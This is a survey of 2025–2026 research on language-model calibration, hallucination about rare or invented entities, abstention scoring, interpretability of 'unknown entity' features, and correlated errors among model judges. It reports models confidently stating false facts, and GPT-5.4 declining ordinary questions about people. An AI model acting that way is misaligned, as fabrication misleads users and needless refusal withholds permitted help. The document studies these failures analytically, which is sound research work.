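Psychologists have found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the hard–easy effect and gives regression to the mean as the simplest explanation. Confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does.

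Suppose a model is right on 60% of all questions, and its confidence moves only half as far from 60% as its true chance of being right. On questions where that chance is 20%, its confidence is 40%, which is 20 points too high. On questions where the chance is 90%, its confidence is 75%, which is 15 points too low. The model's average confidence can match its accuracy over all questions while it is still overconfident about rare facts. Its confidence falls with difficulty, but not far enough. A confidence threshold for answering that was chosen on common facts would therefore allow too many errors on rare ones.

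Results in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) fit part of this pattern. The table gives confidence minus accuracy for four of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| GPT | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Gemini | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3B | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The gap was larger on hard tasks for all 12 models. Eleven of them were already overconfident on the standard tasks, so regression to the mean cannot be the only cause. The hard tasks were also hard for reasons other than the rarity of facts.

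### What models leave out about obscure entities

Even if a model reports its confidence badly, its uncertainty may still affect what it writes. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested this by asking models for every fact they knew about a named entity. They instructed the models to expect only five or ten facts for less popular subjects and to return an empty list for subjects they did not know. A second model checked a sample of the facts against Wikipedia and web pages.

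Precision is the share of a model's stated facts that these documents support, and recall is the share of documented facts that the model stated. Each table cell gives precision, then recall. The columns group entities by their number of Wikidata statements, a rough measure of popularity.

| Model | Under 20 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% / 34% | 64% / 34% | 62% / 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% / 35% | 43% / 37% | 48% / 47% |
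| Llama 4 Scout | 46% / 9% | 43% / 9% | 43% / 9% |

GPT-5.4 stated a smaller share of the documented facts about obscure entities, but the facts it stated were slightly more likely to be supported. This would be expected if the model leaves out what it doesn't know. DeepSeek V3.2 covered almost the same share of the documented facts as GPT-5.4 in every group but added many more unsupported ones, especially about obscure entities. GPT-5.4's higher precision therefore can't be explained by its knowing more of the documented facts.

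The evidence has limits. GPT-5.4's precision differs by only seven points between the most obscure and most popular groups. With 500 sampled facts behind each figure, that is a little over two standard errors, or fewer if errors about the same entity tend to occur together. Unsupported facts may also be true. In the study's main experiment, the documents contradicted only 5% of GPT-5.4's facts and 7% of DeepSeek's, while 28% and 55%, respectively, were neither supported nor contradicted. A small set of documents will miss many true facts about popular entities, which could make precision on them look too low.

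Giordano and Razniewski also tested three models on 100 invented entities, such as the Valdora Strait and the Dresden U-Bahn. Although some of the names were absurd, GPT-5.4 accepted 22 of the entities as real and stated facts about them. DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

Other results show that refusals can have causes unrelated to knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category, possibly because its safety training makes it reluctant to discuss individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at low reasoning effort but only 15 at high effort. With the increase in effort, its recall rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 71% to 54%. The share of contradicted facts hardly changed, so the drop in precision came more from unsupported facts than from demonstrably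 false ones.

### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of short factual questions that, like those in SimpleQA Verified, models must answer without search. GPT-5 generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company aimed for questions that only an expert could answer and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. In the prompt, it tells each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

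Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct answers, i incorrect answers and a abstentions. The two main scores are

index = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a 50% threshold, but the prompt given to the model does not include the size of the penalty.

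GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in early September 2026 with an index of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero.

Since the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 got 67 − 43 = 24% of the questions wrong. The questions it didn't answer correctly made up 33% of the total, so its hallucination rate was 24/33, or about 73%. The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be from 69% to 77%. For Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, the same calculation gives 31.2/64, or about 49%.

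The next table compares these two models with three others from the launch. For those three, the hallucination rates are published figures, and the percentages of wrong answers are calculated from them. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Right, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
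| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | about 49% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% | 74% |

As a rough check on the method, Grok 4's published accuracy and hallucination rate imply an index of about zero, which fits its place near the top of the launch ranking.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku have very different hallucination rates, 81% and 26%, but the answers they gave were about equally reliable. The rate mainly reflects how willing a model is to answer when it doesn't know. Still, Haiku probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. If it had declined at random, it would have got about 42% right by answering everything, which is more than any model managed at launch and unlikely for a small model.

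However, the lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, like Jais 3's low rate, is not evidence of self-knowledge on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1% because it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%, and its index of zero would have placed it fourth at launch. A model this small can answer so few questions correctly that declining is nearly always the right choice, and it can learn to decline almost everything without distinguishing one question from another.

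### Why the hallucination rate rose as models improved

Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, and its answers were more reliable, but its hallucination rate was about 24 points higher. The rate covers only the questions a model missed, which were 64% of the test for Claude 4.1 Opus and 33% for Fable 5.1. One proposed explanation for the higher rate is that the questions a better model still misses are harder.

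Difficulty alone does not explain the increase. A model that recognizes its own ignorance should decline more often when the remaining questions are harder, which would lower the rate. Harder questions raise the rate only if models answer them confidently and wrongly.

Suppose a new model behaves exactly like Claude 4.1 Opus except that it learns the answers to another 31% of the questions. If these are a random selection of the questions Claude 4.1 Opus missed, the hallucination rate stays at 49%. To match Fable 5.1's figures, the new correct answers would have to come mostly from questions that Claude 4.1 Opus declined or answered partially (about 24 of those 33 percentage points), with only 7 of the 31 points it answered wrongly becoming correct.

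Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors survive in larger models, which suggests that learned falsehoods and plausible defaults may persist while a model fills other gaps. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models miss fewer questions. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, those errors could account for about 5% of the questions Claude 4.1 Opus missed but 9% of those Fable 5.1 missed.

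A simpler explanation is that Fable 5.1 answers more readily. It gave a right or wrong answer to about 91% of the questions, compared with 67% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its leaderboard entry used the maximum reasoning effort, which may have contributed, since more effort made Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to state facts. Answering more readily can be reasonable for a model that knows more, but it raises the expected score on this index only for questions where the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

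Testing both models on the same questions would separate these explanations. Jackson and colleagues have released 10% of the questions, chosen to represent the full set. Researchers could compare how often each model gives a wrong answer instead of declining on the released questions that neither answers correctly. If Fable 5.1 answers wrongly more often on those questions, its higher rate is at least partly due to a greater tendency to guess. If both models answer wrongly equally often, the change in which questions remain is the better explanation.

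## Whether internal states register ignorance that the answer hides

On PopQA, classifiers that read a model's internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did. The classifiers may have detected that the model lacked the fact, or only that the question contained an unfamiliar name. Researchers have tried to find out which by locating such signals inside the network, changing them and observing whether the model then answers or abstains.

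### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A model's hidden state at each word fragment is a list of numbers (2,560 in Qwen3-4B), and every layer of the network adds to their values. A probe trained on these numbers learns any difference between its two sets of training examples, even one unrelated to knowledge.

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It is a second network that approximates each hidden state x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

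x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ · dⱼ.

Each direction dⱼ is a fixed list of numbers, its activation aⱼ measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalizes the number of activations above zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. Many have a recognizable meaning, and researchers call them features. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of dⱼ to the hidden state to see what a feature does.

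### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that mark whether a model recognizes an entity. They had Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements about basketball players, movies, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

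They then recorded which features were active at the last word fragment of each name. They scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the features for which it was highest. One such feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men", and on the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

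The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering it with the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all of them and also refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature had a weaker effect, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

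The team found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, and concluded that later training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. If so, this is good evidence for the incentive view, because the model could tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones before it was rewarded for abstaining. The team also found a possible way that recognition affects answering. Some attention heads, the components that copy information from one position in the text to another, retrieve facts from an entity's name. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made these heads draw less on the name.

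### Whether the model uses the feature

Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. A change that large could set off processes that never occur in normal operation. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, which raised abstentions from 132 to 316.

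In the next test, on 400 new questions, the unknown-entity feature was changed only at the last fragment of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range changed the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it as high as steering does raised the rate by 12 points, but the feature never reached that level on any unedited question.

They also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and swapped the feature's values within each pair. Before the swaps, Gemma had abstained on 41 more unknown entities than known ones across 148 pairs. If the feature accounted for this difference, giving the known entities the unknown entities' values should add about 41 abstentions, and the opposite swap should remove about 41. They repeated the test with a broader signal, the direction from the average hidden state of known entities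 to that of unknown ones.

| Signal | Model | Difference reproduced | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the single features is statistically distinguishable from zero, so Che and Li found little sign that either feature affects whether Gemma abstains. The average direction had larger effects, but the pattern in Llama was the opposite of that in Gemma. In Llama, the direction's value was almost enough to produce the abstentions, but removing the direction had little effect, possibly because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction had a much larger effect than adding it.

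Another experiment used 500 entities with a common name and a rare alias, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. The model was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the published known-entity feature recovered none. The hidden state at the name thus contains information that affects whether the model gets the fact right, but that feature does not carry it.

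Most of these edits changed one position in the text at one layer, which could understate a feature's role. Che and Li show this with a separate direction that controls whether a model refuses instructions. Removing it at one position lowered refusals by 5 or 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues got their large drop in refusals by editing the weights, which also applied the change at every layer and position, so the two sets of results are compatible.

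### The commit–abstain circuit

Instead of looking for a feature, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked which components of a network decide between answering and abstaining. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next token a logit. The team listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know" or "Unanswerable", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They then defined the margin

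Δ = (highest logit of an answer token) − (highest logit of an abstention token).

A positive margin Δ means the model leans toward answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Because every component adds its output to the hidden state, the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the two main components of each layer.

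To find the components that matter, the team gave each one a gate that could be set anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to turn every gate on and, in a separate run, pressure to turn every gate off. Most gates shifted under this pressure. The circuit consists of the components whose gates did not. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the circuit contained between 2% and 12% of all components.

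Through the first 80% of the layers, the contributions pushed toward answering, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions, the margin then fell sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the margin kept rising for several more layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push toward answering builds up first and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it. They call this a failure of control, not knowledge, which is close to the incentive view.

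Their interventions support the first half of that conclusion better than they support a remedy. Moderately amplifying the components that promote abstention reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious in general but no better at choosing when to abstain.

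The names of the two groups of components can also mislead. A gate tends to stay open if its component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that pushed toward abstention only on unanswerable questions would also meet this condition, so the method would label it commitment-promoting. This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, far more decisions switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), and the margin became much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

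Training a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.86 for telling answerable from unanswerable questions, compared with 0.78 for the margin and about 0.53 for semantic entropy. The share of answerable questions that were declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Models therefore compute information about answerability that they don't use when deciding whether to answer.

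However, that information concerns a different kind of ignorance. The training questions came from three sets: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Each label depends on the question or the text supplied with it, rather than on what the model has learned. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday has an answer, so a classifier trained on these labels would learn to let the model answer it, even if the model had never seen the date. Nguyen and colleagues state that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions, the kind of error that models make about rare facts.

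### An abstention direction from invented names

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, come closer to missing knowledge. They took questions from Natural Questions and had another model replace the real entity in each with a fictional one. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" They averaged the hidden states at the end of 64 questions of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

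r = mean(fictional) − mean(real).

They scaled r to length 1, then steered Qwen3-4B by adding or subtracting 16 times this direction. Adding it at some of the middle layers made the model abstain more on new questions about fictional entities, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. The questions in each pair share their wording, so r is less likely to reflect unrelated differences in style. A direction computed from two separate collections of questions had smaller effects.

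Adding the direction also made Qwen3-4B decline more questions about real entities, so it too partly raises the model's general tendency to decline. The team built similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and these overlap with r. In one example, the model's original answer was that it couldn't recall a character called Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. After the team subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, the model gave the name of an actress who had supposedly played the part. These experiments show that the direction can control abstention but, as Che and Li found with the entity features, that doesn't establish that the model uses it in normal operation.

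The labels are also a poor guide to what the model knows. A question from Natural Questions counted as answerable because its entity was real, but in the HACK experiments even the larger Llama 3.1 8B failed on most questions from this set. The model therefore probably should have declined many of the questions about real entities.

### Recognizing a name and knowing the fact

To answer a question about an obscure film, a model has to recognize the title and also have learned the particular fact, but it can recognize the title without having learned the fact. Ferrando and colleagues count a film as known once the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets the rest wrong.

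A signal read at the name can't always separate right answers from wrong ones. Language models process text from left to right, so in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the hidden state at the title can't depend on the words after it. A feature read there has the same value whether the sentence continues with "was directed by" or "was released in". Among such statements about a single film, the feature's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is exactly 0.5.

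Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal at the end of the prompt, where the hidden state can reflect the whole question. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, excluding questions the model declined. The same feature is active in ordinary text about undisclosed matters, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. This is closer to recognizing ignorance of a fact, but the test mixed famous and obscure entities, so familiarity with the name may account for some of this separation.

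Models may even do worse on slightly familiar subjects than on wholly unfamiliar ones. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a benchmark of long conversations, but it includes a smaller experiment with short questions about details such as an artwork's dimensions or a research paper's authors. Some of the artworks and papers were real but obscure, including works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were invented. With 50 questions in each category, models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure real ones.

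The team explains this by saying that invented items have no consistent presence in the training data, while obscure real ones often leave traces that encourage a guess. For example, the painter Abir Karmakar's name may appear several times in a model's training data without the dimensions of his painting *Surface 6* ever appearing. If recognizing a name makes a model more willing to answer, the risk of a wrong answer is greatest with entities like this one. But the style of the titles could also play a part, since an invented title such as *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* may sound made up in a way that *Surface 6* does not.

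Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on abstention. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned first, especially on the obscure real items, but Fan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models.

Models also fail to use what they recognize. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those with no exact match in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. They counted every response that did not abstain as a hallucination. Six widely used open models had an average hallucination rate of 16.2% when asked whether a concept exists, but 33.4% when asked what it means. The next table gives rates for four models on smaller sets of terms and names.

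| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Names: existence | Names: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never accepted invented terms as real when asked directly, but it explained about a third of them when the question assumed they existed. The model seems to recognize that the terms are invented but not use that recognition, as the incentive view predicts. But the gap disappeared for invented names of events, places and creative works, 29% of which the model accepted as real when asked directly.

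Two features of the test may exaggerate the gap. A model that denied the existence of everything would have a rate of zero on the existence questions, although many of the models did abstain more on invented concepts than on common real ones. Some invented terms also have a meaning that a reader could work out. "Levamisole dermatitis" combines a real drug with a real skin condition, so explaining it would be a sensible inference. If the model didn't mark its explanation as a guess, the scoring would probably count it as a hallucination.

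### Whether the signal carries over to slightly known entities

Several of these signals come from comparing clear extremes, but a rare fact usually concerns something in between. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained probes on Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, to tell real names from invented ones. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Yet the models strongly preferred a specific completion to a vague but true one. For example, after an unfamiliar person's name and "was born in", they favored a definite place over a phrase such as "his hometown". This preference is not surprising, because base models aren't trained to be cautious.

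The high AUROC is also less relevant to rare facts than it seems. In a sample of names from each of the eight relations tested, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training data, while the median invented name appeared at most twice. Srinivas and colleagues did not divide the real names by rarity, so their results don't show whether the probes would group a name that appears five times with the real names or the invented ones.

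Ferrando and colleagues also discarded partly known entities, and Che and Li reused that team's labels. The LUMOS results for entities that appear only once in the training data suggest that the number of partly known entities could be large.

Jung and Gonen provide the best evidence that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They compared abstention rates on invented concepts with those on real concepts that appear at most 15 times in their corpus. The correlation over 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type was 0.755, compared with 0.322 between invented and common concepts.

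This correlation is compatible with the finding that models treat invented and obscure items differently, because it doesn't depend on how often models decline overall. If one model declined 90% of questions about invented concepts and 60% about rare ones, and another declined 50% and 20%, the correlation would be perfect even though both declined far fewer of the rare ones. The result shows that a model which is cautious about invented concepts tends to be cautious about rare ones, but not that it can tell which facts about a rare concept it has learned.

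There is even less evidence on whether these results hold on other datasets. Itai and colleagues built and tested their direction on pairs made in the same way, and say they have not tested it on other data. The classifier that reads the commit–abstain circuit did transfer to two new question sets without further training. The table gives its accuracy at deciding whether to answer, averaged over 12 models.

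| Question set | Margin alone | Circuit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 87% | 92% |
| SelfAware | 67% | 76% |

The classifier beat the margin for every model on both sets. Some of the gain may come from a better cutoff, because the team tuned the classifier's on held-out data, while the margin's was fixed at zero. The task in both sets is to tell whether a question is answerable, so the results don't show how the classifier would do on answerable questions about rare facts.

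For rare facts, a probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers has a clearer advantage than one trained on real and invented names, because its labels reflect what the model gets right. Such probes also work on some datasets they weren't trained on. Tan and colleagues' probes transferred between trivia and science questions, though P(IK) transferred less reliably. But neither of those question sets separates rare facts from common ones, so the probes may have partly detected how difficult a question was.

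## Whether two models fail on the same facts and give the same wrong answer

Developers can use probes, stated confidence and repeated samples to look for signs of ignorance in the model that gave the answer. They can instead ask a second model the same question and accept the answer only if the two match. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the system can abstain or escalate. How well this works on rare facts depends on how often both models give the same wrong answer.

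### Joint failure and shared wrong answers

Joint failure means that both models answer a question wrongly. A shared wrong answer means that they also give the same false answer. Suppose an obscure composer came from Trondheim. If one model answers Oslo and the other Bergen, both have failed, but their disagreement is a warning. If both answer Oslo, the check accepts the error. The share of questions on which this happens is

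P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong).

With rare facts, the first factor is large whether or not the models resemble each other. If each model is wrong with probability e, and r is the correlation between their errors (counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0), then

P(both wrong) = e² + r · e · (1 − e).

When two models each get 10% of questions wrong, a correlation of 0.2 between their errors nearly triples the share of questions both get wrong, from 1% to 2.8%. When each gets 70% wrong, the same correlation raises that share only from 49% to 53%.

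Checking whether two models agree can still work if the second factor is small. The next table uses 1,000 questions about rare facts. Each model answers 300 correctly, and they are both right on 130 and both wrong on 530.

| Joint failures with the same answer | Matching and right | Matching and wrong | Matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 130 | 27 | 17% |
| 25% | 130 | 133 | 51% |
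| 60% | 130 | 318 | 71% |

The two models fail on the same facts equally often in all three rows, but their matching answers are fairly reliable in the first row and mostly wrong in the last.

### Common data and common cutoffs

Developers train on many of the same public sources, so a fact stated on only one obscure page is rare in all of their training data. Kandpal and colleagues found high correlations between document counts in five corpora, which supports this. Similar filters could also make the same facts rare across models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* took its questions from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, and developers who use similar filters would lose the same pages.

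That study also tested whether document counts in one public corpus predict what models from many developers recall. Each question had two published answers, such as 26 and 27 August for Mother Teresa's birthday, and the team counted the documents supporting each. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the more common answer was associated with a 10-point drop in the share of questions where models failed to recall the fact. This is only an association, but it suggests that facts rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others, since most of the 32 models' training data is secret.

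The models did not all fail on the same questions. For every question, at least one of the 32 models gave a published answer without adding a false one. But on 206 of the 1,094 questions, no model gave all the published answers, and models were more likely to omit the less common answer as the imbalance between the two grew. Both answers were valid here, but if the more common answer to another question were false, the same imbalance would lead many models to the same error.

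Two models can also miss the same facts because of their training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. Neither model can have learned about an event that happened after both cutoffs, however large the model. If a town has elected a new mayor since then, both models may name the previous one, because that answer was once correct. A question about a person who first became known after the cutoffs has no such outdated answer, so the models' guesses are more likely to differ.

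Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They tested 15 models without search, and only one correctly answered a four-option question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling. Random guessing would produce three or four correct answers. They attribute this result to training cutoffs, but several of the models came out in 2026. For those models, sparse coverage of the ruling in the training data is at least as likely an explanation.

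### Failing on the same questions

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, measured joint failure on questions without listed options. Human annotators labeled the answers of 17 models to 827 Arabic questions. About 45% were factual questions, many about obscure facts, and the rest included trick questions, myths and arithmetic. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated

overlap = (questions on which both hallucinated)/(questions on which at least one did).

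Models from the same developer had high overlaps, including 69.8% for two Qwen models. Models that hallucinated on most questions, such as Jais and OpenAI's o3, also tended to overlap heavily with many other models. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was low, often below 35%.

These figures depend heavily on how often each model hallucinates, so the table also shows the overlap expected if the two models' errors were independent, and the largest overlap their hallucination rates allow.

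| Pair | Share of questions with a hallucination | Overlap if independent | Observed overlap | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B and 235B | 61% and 59% | 43% | 69.8% | 97% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 58% and 55% | 39% | 65.8% | 95% |
| Claude Opus and Sonnet | 33% and 36% | 21% | 61.6% | 92% |

Of these three pairs, the Qwen models have the highest overlap, but the Claude models' overlap exceeds chance by the most. Sonnet hallucinated on about 79% of the questions on which Opus did, more than twice the 36% expected if their errors were independent.

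Alansari and Luqman interpret GPT-5's low overlap as a sign that it fails on fewer and more distinct questions. It did fail on fewer, hallucinating on only 25% of them, but the low overlap doesn't show that those questions were more distinct. Even if Qwen3 235B had hallucinated on every question that GPT-5 did, their overlap would be only 42%, because Qwen also hallucinated on many others.

The choice of questions also raises the overlaps. The researchers selected 327 of the questions by testing a larger set and keeping only those on which at least three of the 17 models hallucinated. More importantly, overlap does not measure whether two models gave the same false answer. Two Qwen models that fail on the same question about an obscure village may place it in different countries.

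### Choosing the same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared wrong answers using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
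|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm chose the same answer more often than random choice would predict. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of these questions. The two have no publicly stated connection, so this suggests an undisclosed relationship between the models.

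Models gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or an architecture, and also if they were more accurate. On Helm, the paper's regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%. A developer who chooses two leading models from different companies may therefore find that their errors overlap more than expected.

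The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the similarity. Some wrong options are easy to rule out, and if both models reject the same one of three wrong options, they will match half the time rather than a third of the time, even if they guess between the other two. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the similarity between accurate models. Both models are marked wrong on nearly all of these questions because both know the right answer, and these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors because they make few real ones.

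Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. This judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had given the same ones. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

Wrong answers matched even more often in the law test by Manrique and colleagues. On the 305 four-option questions, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be the share of wrong models that picked the most popular wrong option, which would be higher than a rate calculated over pairs. For example, if two of three wrong models match, the share is 67%, but only one of the three pairs matches. Some of the hardest questions were also ambiguous or referred to a document the models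 had not received.

The team then let all 15 models vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. But the models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. It fell short of the best model partly because the weakest models' votes counted as much as those of the strongest.

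They also note that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and infer that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all 15 models had picked one of the four options at random, at least one would still have been right on about 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

### The effective number of judges

Correlated errors mean that ten models provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Suppose n judges each have errors with variance v, and every pair of judges has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

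v · (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how many independent judges a group of ten model judges was equivalent to. The ten were made from five small open models with two prompts each, and they chose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.206, or about 4.9.

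On a smaller set of 400 pairs, the team compared these ten judges with leading commercial models.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

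The three leading models made far fewer errors, but they still shared many of them despite coming from different companies. Combining strong and weak judges raised the effective number but was no more accurate than the majority vote of those three. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

These judges had only two options, so whenever two were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. The same is true of verifiers that can only accept or reject an answer. But two models that each have to produce a birthday can both be wrong and give different dates. The judges' task also mostly tests how well they judge responses, so the correlation on rare facts could be different.

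Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, seem to have found that different models make mostly different errors. They had models decide whether research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. The team concludes that such verifiers are not interchangeable.

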